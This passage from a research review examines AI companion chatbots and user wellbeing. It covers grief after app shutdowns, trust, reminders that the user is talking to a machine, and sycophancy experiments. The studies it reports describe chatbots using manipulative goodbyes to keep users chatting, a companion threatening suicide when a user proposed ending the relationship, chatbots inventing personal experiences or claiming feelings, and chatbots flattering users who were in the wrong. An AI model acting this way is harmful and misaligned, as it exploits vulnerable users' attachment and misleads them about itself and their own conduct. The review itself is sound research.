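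Still, the grief is well documented. When the companion app Soulmate shut down, most of the 58 users one researcher questioned described a real loss, often as a kind of death, and many tried to recreate their companion on another platform. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that seemed to be by or about teenagers. Knowing that the companion was artificial did not protect users from guilt, grief or distress.

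These cases show that some users' distress goes far beyond the mild sadness in the paid trial, and that a company can cause it with a software update. Half of the 30 changes were at least partly for safety or legal reasons, so a measure meant to protect users can hurt those who are already attached. Grief doesn't prove that the attachment was unhealthy, since people also grieve for pets and friends who were good for them. It also doesn't show that users had stopped enjoying the chatbot, and many presumably missed it because they enjoyed it.

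### Messages that make it harder to leave

Some companion apps try to keep people talking after they have said goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user on six apps, holding 200 conversations on each and saying goodbye after four exchanges. They judged the app's reply to the goodbye manipulative in 59% of conversations on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI, 13.5% on Chai and none on Flourish, a wellness app.

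The researchers then tested such replies on 1,161 people who had just spent fifteen minutes with a chatbot. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of the replies and rated how likely they were to stop using the app.

| Reply to the user's goodbye | Average time spent afterwards | Average messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
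| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| A complaint about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that the chatbot exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The researchers' headline result is that manipulative goodbyes increase engagement by up to 14 times. That multiple is large largely because hardly anyone wrote anything after an ordinary goodbye. The most effective reply kept people for about 80 seconds longer.

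The hint of one more thing to say may also be the most troubling reply, because it didn't make people more inclined to quit the app. In a further experiment, it made people much more curious about what was coming but no more likely to think that continuing would be enjoyable. This is a small example of wanting something more without liking it more, though this kind of curiosity is far from dependence. With the other replies, many people kept replying to be polite or to object. Of those who carried on and whose messages the researchers examined, three quarters repeated that they were leaving.

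The researchers had told these people to say goodbye when their time was up, so they had not decided to leave. People with their own reason to leave might be harder to keep in the chat. Many real conversations also end without a goodbye. In the three sets of chats that De Freitas and colleagues checked, users said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and more often in long ones.

The audit doesn't show that companies wrote these lines on purpose. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and a possessive boyfriend in a role-play might grab someone's arm because such characters do that in fiction. But companies earn more when people stay longer, so they have little reason to remove lines that keep people chatting.

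Companion chatbots can put more pressure on users during a long relationship than in a single goodbye. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them shared parts of their chats. The companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and escalated the relationship unprompted. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online forums and contacted some people who had already posted about their experiences, so we can't tell from this study how common such threats are. But a user who stays after such a threat may be staying out of guilt or fear, and the company couldn't tell that from enjoyment by looking at its usage figures.

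## Does trusting the chatbot help or harm its user?

Trusting a chatbot probably both helps and harms its user, but researchers have barely tested either effect. Psychotherapy patients who have a good bond with their therapist tend to do better, and people who trust a chatbot may likewise get more out of it. However, in the four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues, users who trusted the chatbot more were more dependent on it. The effect of trust depends largely on what people trust a chatbot to do and whether it deserves that trust.

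### Competence, honesty and goodwill

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they owe a friend an apology might trust it to judge the quarrel well (competence), to tell them if they were in the wrong (honesty), or to want things to turn out well for them (goodwill). *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (2026) measured all three by asking people whether an AI assistant had the expertise for its task, was honest, and had their best interests in mind.

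People can have one kind of trust without the others. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 Americans who had at some point found a chatbot empathic. Most did not think AI could care about them or share their feelings, but they said its detailed understanding and useful help had led them to reveal more sensitive information than they otherwise would have. Thinking a chatbot is good at helping may be enough to make people confide in it.

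Goodwill is the hardest of the three to make sense of, because it isn't clear that software can wish anybody well. The company behind it does have aims, which usually include keeping subscribers. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) therefore separates trust in an assistant from trust in its developer. A user who tells a companion about an affair is also trusting the company with the record. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, points out that few users read the terms of service that apply to such confessions.

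Questionnaires measure how much users trust a chatbot. To find out whether that trust is warranted, researchers also have to examine the chatbot, for example by checking how often its advice is sound. Trust may be warranted when a user asks about chemistry but not when they ask about a quarrel and the chatbot has only their side of it. People can also trust a chatbot too little, as when someone ignores its correct advice to see a doctor.

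### Confiding and forming a bond

The simplest argument for trust is that people have to say what is wrong before anyone can help them. Grohol describes an experiment by Lucas and colleagues in which people who knew they were talking to a computer interviewer reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress than people who talked to a human one. Grohol's explanation is that they worried less about the computer's opinion of them. That isn't quite the same as trusting it. People sometimes tell a stranger what they would never tell their family, because the stranger's opinion doesn't matter. Confiding doesn't guarantee a benefit either, since Character.AI users who disclosed more had lower wellbeing.

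There is much more evidence about the working alliance between therapists and patients, which includes their bond and their agreement about the goals of therapy and how to pursue them. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) combined 295 studies of more than 30,000 patients and found a correlation of 0.28 between alliance and outcome in face-to-face therapy. This means that alliance predicts about 8% of the variation in outcomes (0.28 squared). Alliance measured early in treatment predicts about 5%, according to *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022).

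Even measuring the alliance early in therapy can't prove that it causes recovery. Patients who feel better after two sessions may warm to their therapist because they feel better, and hopeful people may find it easier both to form a bond and to recover. *Assessing the Alliance–Outcome Association Adjusted for Patient Characteristics and Treatment Processes* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2020) describes a debate about whether the alliance is only a by-product of such factors.

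The same uncertainty affects studies of chatbots built for mental health. *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives* reports that, in the first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, the chatbot had promising effects on symptoms and users formed an alliance with it comparable to one with a human therapist. But the researchers randomly assigned access to the chatbot, not the strength of the alliance, so the trial can't show that the alliance produced the improvement.

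*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (Hull, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed 299 adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety. Those who formed a stronger alliance with the chatbot early on had better outcomes. Average symptoms fell considerably within ten weeks, although 57% of participants were in a group that did not respond. The study had no comparison group, and some of the researchers worked for the chatbot's maker, Slingshot AI.

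Frequent use may also create a bond. In *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot called Ash, all four measures of how much people used it predicted their alliance with it at week four. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* also found that people with a stronger alliance used chatbots more often, but it didn't establish which came first.

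It's also uncertain how far findings about human therapists apply to companion chatbots. *A bridge, not a destination* (2026) raises the possibility that users project human qualities onto the software and so feel a mutual bond where there is none. Disagreement is also part of a good alliance. *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026) explains that therapists sometimes have to challenge patients, which can strain the relationship for a while. A patient who trusts the therapist is presumably more willing to stay and think about the criticism. Grohol argues that general chatbots tend to agree with their users. If so, people may come to trust a chatbot but never hear from it the difficult things that trust would help them accept.

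### One chatbot, three descriptions

Researchers can't easily assign people to trust a chatbot, but they can vary what people are told about it. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) recruited 310 people to try a mental health chatbot for about half an hour. They told each participant, at random, that the chatbot cared about them, had no motives, or was manipulative. About half of the participants talked to GPT-3 and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that follows fixed rules.

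The descriptions changed how people judged GPT-3:

| Average rating of GPT-3 | Told it cared | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy (1–7) | 5.1 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| Effective at giving mental health advice (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Want to talk to it again (1–7) | 4.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Generally helpful (1–7, differences not significant) | 5.0 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
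| User's own frustration (1–20, differences not significant) | 6.1 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

People rated ELIZA, a poor chatbot, at about 2 out of 7 for trustworthiness no matter what they had heard about it. They also did not believe everything the researchers told them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told the chatbot was caring came to believe it, but only 44% of those told it was manipulative did.

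The warning seems to have lowered trust more than the kind description raised it. The gap in trust between "caring" and "no motives" was about half a point, with a margin of error of 0.6, roughly estimated from the reported figures. The kind description had a clearer effect on how people rated the advice.

The study did not measure wellbeing. The closest it came was a question about frustration, which asked how insecure, discouraged, irritated, stressed and annoyed people had felt. Average frustration did not differ significantly between the three groups. But when the researchers regrouped GPT-3's users by what they had come to believe about it, those who thought it was caring averaged 4.8, compared with 8.3 for those who thought it had no motives and 8.6 for those who thought it was manipulative. Trust may have made the conversations less stressful, or people may have decided that the chatbot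 cared because their conversations went smoothly. Comparing the original three groups avoids this ambiguity, but with only about 50 people in each, that comparison could have missed a modest effect.

Pataranutaporn and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which users' beliefs about a chatbot affect how they talk to it, and its replies then confirm those beliefs. The evidence for this loop is stronger for suspicious users than for trusting ones. When people thought GPT-3 was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. When people thought it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive on one of two measures, but their own messages did not clearly change.

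Later work has left the question about wellbeing open. Banks and Li (2026), in *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability*, recruited passers-by in places such as shopping venues and a museum to talk to a Replika companion called Jackie for fifteen minutes. Beforehand, participants read either that Jackie had a "deep mind and emotion" or that it had neither. Those who read the first description found it somewhat easier to imagine feeling in step with Jackie, but not to imagine that Jackie would inspire or improve them. Average ratings for both were low, at 2.6 and 3.3 out of 7. Believing that a chatbot has a mind is different from trusting it, and Banks and Li measured wellbeing only before the conversation.

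Trust could plausibly affect wellbeing directly, through placebo effects. *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning* (2025) notes that these effects depend on patients' expectations, on how competent and empathic they think a clinician is, and on trust. The article proposes, but does not test, the idea that AI could strengthen both placebo effects and nocebo effects, in which people feel worse because they expect to.

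### Trust and dependence in the ChatGPT trial

Fang and colleagues' trial is the main source of evidence that trust might do harm. At the end of the four weeks, participants rated how reliable and competent they found ChatGPT and how emotionally secure they felt with it. After adjusting for dependence after the first week and other factors, the researchers found that each extra unit of trust went with 0.13 points more dependence on the five-point scale (β = 0.13). For problematic use, β was 0.05. Trust had no clear link with loneliness (0.01) or with how much people socialised (0.03).

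Fang and colleagues present the finding as a hypothesis for later studies to test. Because they measured trust and final dependence at the same time, they can't tell which came first. Someone who came to rely on ChatGPT during the month might have started to trust it as a result. They also didn't assign people to trust it more or less, so a third factor could explain the link. For instance, someone ChatGPT helped through a bad week might have ended the month both more trusting and more dependent.

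The two measures also overlap, since feeling emotionally secure with a chatbot is fairly close to feeling that one needs it. The analysis used a single score for trust, so it can't show whether dependence was associated with confidence in ChatGPT's competence or with affection for it.

Chance is a less convincing explanation. The researchers tested nearly 50 possible predictors of four outcomes, so about ten results would appear significant even if none of the predictors mattered. But chance alone would produce a link as strong as the one between trust and dependence in fewer than one in a thousand tests. The link between trust and problematic use was weaker. Dropout could also have distorted both links, because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the study, and those who disliked or distrusted the chatbot may have been quicker to leave.

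Depending on something reliable can be sensible. But the dependence scale includes a question about whether people feel "an unbearable emptiness" when the chatbot distances itself, so a high score would be a bad sign. Few people scored high, and the average after the first week was 1.45, where 1 is the lowest possible score.

### Trusting a companion too much

Real conversations show what excessive trust in a companion chatbot might look like. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 114 conversations donated by 110 Replika and Character.AI users, leaving out those that were only storytelling. It looked for signs of emotional overreliance, such as compulsive use or leaving important decisions to the chatbot, and separately for signs of harm. Some users expected the chatbot to care for them, and some had lost confidence in their own judgment.

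About 63% of the conversations contained at least one sign of overreliance, but only 10.5%, or 12 conversations, contained visible harm, so at least 60 of the 72 conversations with signs of overreliance showed no visible harm. Transcripts don't show everything that happened to these people offline, though, and only 167 of the 303 people in the original survey agreed to share their chats. Those with the most painful conversations may have kept them private.

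People may also trust a chatbot more as they use it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) reports that after 28 days of five-minute conversations about personal issues, people's preference for seeking support from humans fell by 10.3% and their preference for AI rose by 11.6%. It argues that good experiences change what people believe AI can do for them emotionally.

Some of that added trust may be warranted, because Shi and colleagues found that people expected less support from an AI than they later felt they had received. But people may extend the trust too far, for example by treating a chatbot's skill at comforting them after a quarrel as evidence that it can judge who was right.

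### How much is "you were right" worth?

An invented example shows how harmful this can be. Someone has 200 quarrels and is in the right in 100 of them. After each one, they describe it to a friend and to a flatterer. The friend says "you were right" about 90 of the 100 quarrels where that is true and 20 of the 100 where it isn't. The flatterer says it about 95 and 90.

| | Says "you were right" when the person was right | Says it when the person was wrong | Chance the person was right, after hearing it |
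|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 90 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 90 ÷ 110 = 82% |
| Flatterer | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 95 ÷ 185 = 51% |

Before asking anyone, the person has a 50% chance of being right. Hearing "you were right" from the friend raises it to 82%, but hearing it from the flatterer raises it only to 51%, because the flatterer would have said it almost regardless of what happened.

Someone who mistakenly trusts the flatterer as much as the friend will be 82% sure they were right when the flatterer says so, though they should be only 51% sure. If they refuse to apologise whenever they are told they were right, they will wrongly refuse 20 times after listening to the friend and 90 times after listening to the flatterer.

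It's hard to tell a flatterer from a friend by experience. When the person was right, the flatterer is correct slightly more often than the friend. The flatterer does worse only when the person was wrong, and people seldom find out for certain that they were wrong in a quarrel. Flattery can also make people trust the flatterer more.

Some of the friend's 20 mistakes may come from kindness, and others from having heard only one side. An honest chatbot would make the second kind too, so its praise deserves trust only if the chatbot is also competent to judge.

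Feeling that a chatbot is trustworthy may be enough for comfort in the moment, because "you were right" is equally soothing from a flatterer or an honest chatbot if the user believes it. Once users realise that the flatterer nearly always says it, the words should lose most of their power to comfort, even when they are true.

### Does a chatbot's benefit depend on trust?

Momentary relief doesn't seem to require believing that the chatbot cares. De Freitas and colleagues' participants felt less lonely after talking to a chatbot they knew was software, and most of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed valued a chatbot's help without thinking it cared about them. But neither study varied how much people trusted the chatbot, and they may still have trusted it to understand them or give useful replies.

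The experiment with three descriptions shows that describing a chatbot differently can change how much people trust it, and that people rate the same chatbot's advice more highly when they expect it to care. No one has tested whether that expectation makes them feel better, or more dependent after a month. Researchers could find out by randomly giving people different descriptions of the same companion and following their wellbeing for several weeks.

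The effect of making users' trust more accurate is also unknown. Researchers could tell some users how often a chatbot's past praise was deserved, tell others nothing, and compare the two groups' wellbeing and decisions. If the chatbot often gave undeserved praise, the informed users might make better decisions but take less comfort from the praise.

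## Does honesty about being a machine weaken the comfort?

Honesty about being a machine probably weakens the comfort, but only a little. People rate the same reply as less caring when they think an AI wrote it than when they think a person did. They still find it comforting, and most companion chatbot users already know they are talking to software. A chatbot can admit to being an AI and then claim to have feelings or a childhood, which may mislead users more than not saying it is an AI.

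### Changing the author but not the words

If people prefer a person's reply to a chatbot's, the person may have written something better, or people may like knowing that a person wrote it. A crossed design separates these explanations. Researchers give some participants a reply from a person and others a reply from an AI. Within each group, they tell some participants that a person wrote the reply and others that an AI did.

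Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used this design with people who had described a difficult situation in their lives. Replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made them feel more heard than replies from other people did, but they felt less heard if they believed an AI had written the reply. Wakslak said the two effects were similar in size (quoted in Labroots, 2024).

*AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to longer exchanges. German students spent about 15 minutes trading answers to personal questions with an unseen partner. Other students had written some of the partners' answers in advance, and PaLM 2, an older Google model, had written the rest while playing invented students. Afterwards, participants rated how close they felt to their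 partner on a scale from 1 to 9.

| Who wrote the partner's answers | Participants told it was a person | Participants told it was an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Other students | 3.85 | about 3.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 4.48 | about 3.7 |

The right-hand figures are rough calculations from the reported averages. Overall, the AI label lowered closeness by 0.45 points, or about a quarter of a standard deviation. The drop seems to have been larger for the AI's answers than for the human ones, but that difference was not statistically significant. People also wrote shorter answers when they thought they were talking to an AI, so they may have felt less close partly because they made less effort.

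Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, used a simpler way to keep the words constant across nine studies with 6,282 people in total. AI wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had written theirs. In the first study, people described a recent emotional experience, waited a minute and read a reply to it. Those who thought a person had written the reply rated it 0.34 standard deviations more empathic than those who thought AI had. They also felt more mutual warmth and trust, by 0.43 standard deviations.

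In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Dora Zhao (2025) repeated this study with 272 people and a newer model and found differences of 0.47 and 0.37. Even so, people who thought an AI had replied rated the reply's empathy above 8 out of 10 on average.

Other experiments have found smaller effects. For medical advice, *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports a difference in empathy of 0.27. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, asked people to rate advice meant for a friend facing a break-up. Labelling the advice as human or AI made no significant difference in their first experiment, but the label may have been too easy to miss, since they excluded nearly a third of the participants for misremembering their instructions. With clearer labels, people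 rated the advice labelled as human 0.26 standard deviations higher for quality and 0.21 higher for sharing the friend's emotions.

Given a choice, many people prefer a human. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants would rather wait days or weeks for a person's reply than get an immediate one from a chatbot, according to Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection*. In the first three experiments of Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht's *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026), participants who knew the true source chose a human reply 57% to 62% of the time. Yet when they chose the AI, they rated its replies more highly than the human ones. The AI's lead shrank from more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale to about 0.2 when the human replies came from crisis responders and other people selected for their empathy. These participants were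 only imagining painful events, such as a father's death. People in real distress might care more about who is replying.

### Why people who know still feel comforted

These results are compatible with the comfort that companion users report. The experiments compare an AI with a person, but someone alone at night may have no one to talk to. A chatbot's reply can be less comforting than the same words from a friend, but it can still be much better than nothing, as it was in De Freitas and colleagues' experiments.

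An AI's replies can also be good enough to make up for the AI label. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* notes that when the labels in Yin and colleagues' experiment were true, people felt equally heard by the AI and by a person. It describes another experiment in which people benefited from a 25-minute emotional conversation whether they believed their partner was an AI or a human. This second result is more relevant to wellbeing than ratings of a single message.

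Some kinds of comfort depend less on who is speaking. Rubin and colleagues found that the label mattered mainly for replies that emphasised sharing people's feelings or caring about them. In Dora Zhao's repeat, the label clearly lowered ratings of sharing and caring, but its effect on how well people felt understood was smaller and not statistically significant. A chatbot can get the details of a quarrel right even if it feels nothing, so people have less reason to discount the understanding in a reply when they know it came from a machine.

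People may also react to a chatbot as if it had a mind while knowing that it doesn't. *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* distinguishes this automatic reaction from conscious belief. *To chat or bot to chat* recounts an example from the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's assistant began confiding in his early chatbot, ELIZA, despite knowing how limited it was.

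It's unclear how well the label experiments predict the reactions of long-term users. Most participants read short messages from a stranger and rated them immediately. Researchers can't repeat the experiment with somebody's Replika, because its user already knows it's software. Long-term users may mind talking to a machine less than the participants did, because people who dislike confiding in machines have probably given up on companion apps. But a machine's limits might matter more with time, for example when a user falls ill and their companion of two years can't visit.

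### Would reminders protect users?

Some US states now require companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Supporters expect people to depend less on a chatbot if they remember that it has no human feelings. In *Message Humanness as a Predictor of AI's Perception as Human*, 31 of 92 people who talked to HeartBot, a health chatbot, thought it was human.

Some users know that a chatbot isn't human and believe it is conscious anyway. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations that had become delusional and found that every user had treated the chatbot as sentient. One user told the chatbot that it was as self-aware "as I am as a human". Reminding that person that it wasn't human would probably have changed little.

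UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises a 2026 opinion article by Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology. They argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know they are talking to a machine and become attached anyway, so reminders may not help. Reminders could also make isolated people feel lonelier, and the researchers fear that a few people might even think of suicide as a way to join the chatbot.

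They also suggest that reminders could deepen attachment. In *Ask the expert*, an interview with Higley (2026), Campos-Castillo explains that people confide in chatbots partly because they don't expect a machine to judge or tease them, and that confiding strengthens attachment. One user in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt able to open up because "there was no real person in the conversation who could judge me".

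This part of the argument is weaker, because a reminder that the chatbot is a machine gives users who already know it no new reason to confide. People also don't always confide more in machines. Kleinert and colleagues' participants revealed about as much about themselves whether their partner was labelled a human or a machine, and PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment that found the opposite of what Campos-Castillo expects.

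*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people that tested a reminder. Participants discussed a real quarrel with a flattering version of GPT-4o. Some were randomly assigned to see no label, and others to see a permanent banner reading "This chatbot is AI, not human." The banner made no detectable difference to how understood and cared for people felt, how much they trusted the chatbot or whether they wanted to use it again. The differences were all below 0.08 standard deviations, much smaller than the effect of the label in Rubin and colleagues' first study. That makes sense, because Rubin and colleagues changed whom people thought they were hearing from, while the banner told people something they presumably already knew.

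People may also stop noticing a permanent banner. *The Transparency Trap* (2026) tested disclaimers on AI-generated information, and people reported about as much influence with a banner at the top as with no disclaimer. Some took AI disclaimers as a sign of honesty, so the disclaimers may not have worked as warnings.

Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment had one short chat, so the results can't show whether months of reminders would reduce dependence or upset isolated people. Researchers could find out by randomly assigning regular companion chatbot users to receive different reminders, or none, and tracking both outcomes. Timing may also matter, since Laestadius and Campos-Castillo expect reminders to do more harm during a conversation about loneliness than during a less emotional one.

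### Admitting to being an AI but claiming a childhood

A chatbot that is truthfully labelled as an AI can still say false things about itself. In Kleinert and colleagues' study, some people knew that their partner was an AI but still read its invented accounts of a student's memories and friendships. By the end, they felt about 1 point closer to this partner on the nine-point scale. The inventions may be part of the reason. PaLM 2's characters revealed more about themselves than the real students did, and among people who thought their partner was human, those whose partners revealed more felt closer.

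*When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"* (Goel, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) examines invented personal experiences in AI support for people caring for relatives with dementia. On online forums, carers drew on their own experience to advise other carers, warn them or ease their guilt. The researchers then told three AI models to respond like a peer. The models used the first person less than the carers did, but they sometimes made up personal experiences. Because the researchers had asked for peer-like replies, the study doesn't show how often chatbots do this unprompted.

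A chatbot that invents a personal experience can mislead someone even when its advice is kind. Suppose a woman feels guilty about moving her father into a care home, and another carer writes that she felt the same and that the guilt faded within months. The woman has learned something about what might happen to her. The same message from a chatbot may be just as soothing, but the experience it describes never happened.

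Claims to have feelings are harder to judge, because people disagree about whether software could feel anything. But models learn from human writing, which is full of such claims, so a chatbot's claim to be sad is poor evidence that it is. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, the chatbot claimed emotions or implied that it was sentient in all but one participant's conversations. It was 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply sentience in the three messages after a user expressed romantic interest. These were extreme cases, and ordinary conversations probably contain fewer such claims.

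A chatbot's false claims about itself can hurt even people who don't believe them. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) describes how a Character.AI chatbot's claims to be "real" made a user long for that to be true, so knowing it was artificial became painful. In this case, the chatbot's own claims helped cause the kind of sadness that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo worry will come from reminding users that a chatbot is artificial.

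Chatbots could perhaps drop such claims without leaving users much worse off. The warmer chatbots in Kirk and colleagues' trial didn't measurably improve emotional health, though the trial didn't isolate the effect of false claims. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that making a chatbot more humanlike led people to see it as more human, but affected their trust and engagement only in some groups.

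### Does comfort from a false belief count?

Imagine a widower who gets weekly letters that he thinks are from an old friend. The friend died a year ago, and his daughter has been writing them out of kindness. The widower feels less lonely, but he wanted his friend to remember him, and that isn't happening. A user who believes that a chatbot loves them is arguably in much the same position. They want someone to care about them but get only the feeling that someone does. The belief may also lead to bad decisions, such as turning down an invitation to avoid leaving the chatbot alone.

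*The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* argues that real recognition has to be voluntary, conscious and mutual, and that a chatbot's words are none of these. Kind words from a person you are dangling off a skyscraper mean little because that person has little choice, and a chatbot has even less. On this view, honesty doesn't solve the problem, since a user who knows they are talking to a machine still isn't getting recognition.

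Some researchers reply that relief is worth having whatever causes it. Wenger and colleagues describe this view, which judges support by how the recipient feels and whether it meets their needs. The view is convincing for a single bad night, when feeling calmer may be most of what someone needs, but less so for a relationship that lasts years, because few people would choose to live among friends who secretly felt nothing for them.

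Users may also have no false belief to correct. Readers can cry over a novel without thinking that its characters exist, and a user may treat a companion's affection as part of a story they are helping to write. *Beyond humanism* describes something similar, in that users can know they are talking to a computer and still feel that they are talking to "someone". If their comfort doesn't depend on a false belief, telling them the truth doesn't weaken it.

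But people can stop treating a companion as fiction without noticing. Readers rarely feel guilty about closing a book, whereas some users in Namvarpour and colleagues' study felt guilty about leaving the chatbot. Users' behavior is therefore a better guide to whether they are treating it as fiction than what they say they believe. Someone who enjoys a companion's stories about its childhood may well be treating them as fiction, but a user who cancels dinner with a friend because the companion says it will be lonely is acting as if the claim were true.

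## What does a flattering chatbot do to the people who trust it?

After one conversation with a flattering chatbot, people are more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends than people who talked to a critical one. They also trust the flattering chatbot more. Over three weeks, flattery seems to make people slightly less satisfied with their social lives, though they spend no less time with others. But how harmful flattery looks depends on whether researchers compare it with criticism, neutral advice or no advice.

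### How often chatbots side with the user

Most research on sycophancy uses factual questions with clear answers, as *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) points out. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, looked at personal advice instead. They measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o and others from Google, Anthropic and Meta, endorsed what a user had done or was thinking of doing. Leaving out replies that took no clear side, they calculated:

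endorsement rate = endorsing replies ÷ (endorsing replies + disapproving replies)

On about 3,000 ordinary requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum members had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the posters 51% of the time on average.

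One poster had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to the news site The Decoder, the most popular human answer was that visitors should take their rubbish home, but GPT-4o called the poster's "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable. The models also endorsed 47% of statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

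The paper's headline figure is that AI affirms users 49% more often than humans do. This seems to be the average gap in percentage points across the three sets of prompts (48, 51 and 47), rather than an increase of about half. The figure also depends on which humans the AI is compared with. The human rate for the forum posts is 0% because the paper used only posts that the forum had condemned, and strangers on a forum for judging people are probably harsher than a friend would be. However, Cheng and colleagues got similar results when they used judgments from paid online workers instead.

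### Surer of being right

Cheng and colleagues then tested how such replies affect people, in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US. In two of them, participants imagined being at fault in a dispute from the Reddit forum and read a reply that either took their side or said they were in the wrong.

In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable" (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, preprint of the same title).

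| Difference between flattering and critical replies | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the adviser's competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
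| Likelihood of asking the same adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All of these scales run up to 7. Flattery had a smaller effect on people discussing their own conflicts, perhaps because they already had firm views. In the imagined conflicts, participants also wrote a message to the other person, and 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a flattering one. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

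In one experiment, researchers told some participants that a human had written a flattering reply and told others that an AI had. Those who were told it was an AI trusted the writer less, but the flattery changed their judgment just as much.

Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective, which suggests that trust increases its effect. But people who were already sure they were right may have found a reply objective because it agreed with them. Participants were about equally likely to describe the flattering and critical chatbots as objective.

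The biggest weakness of these experiments is that nobody received a neutral reply, so the one-point difference in the third experiment combines any confidence that flattery added with any that criticism took away. Cheng and colleagues did find, however, that people often took neutral replies as agreement. Another weakness is that the critical version disapproved of everyone who discussed a real conflict, regardless of fault. Some of these people may have done nothing wrong, in which case the flattering version was closer to the truth.

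*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* describes an experiment with 1,099 people that compared a flattering chatbot with a neutral one. After a single conversation, people who had used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who had used the neutral one. This suggests that criticism may account for part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions, though, so flattery might still make people surer of themselves.

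All this research also relies on what people said they would do. Nobody checked whether they later apologised, and someone who feels justified after talking to a chatbot may soften when they meet the other person.

### Three weeks of agreement

The main study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to a flattering, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics where agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

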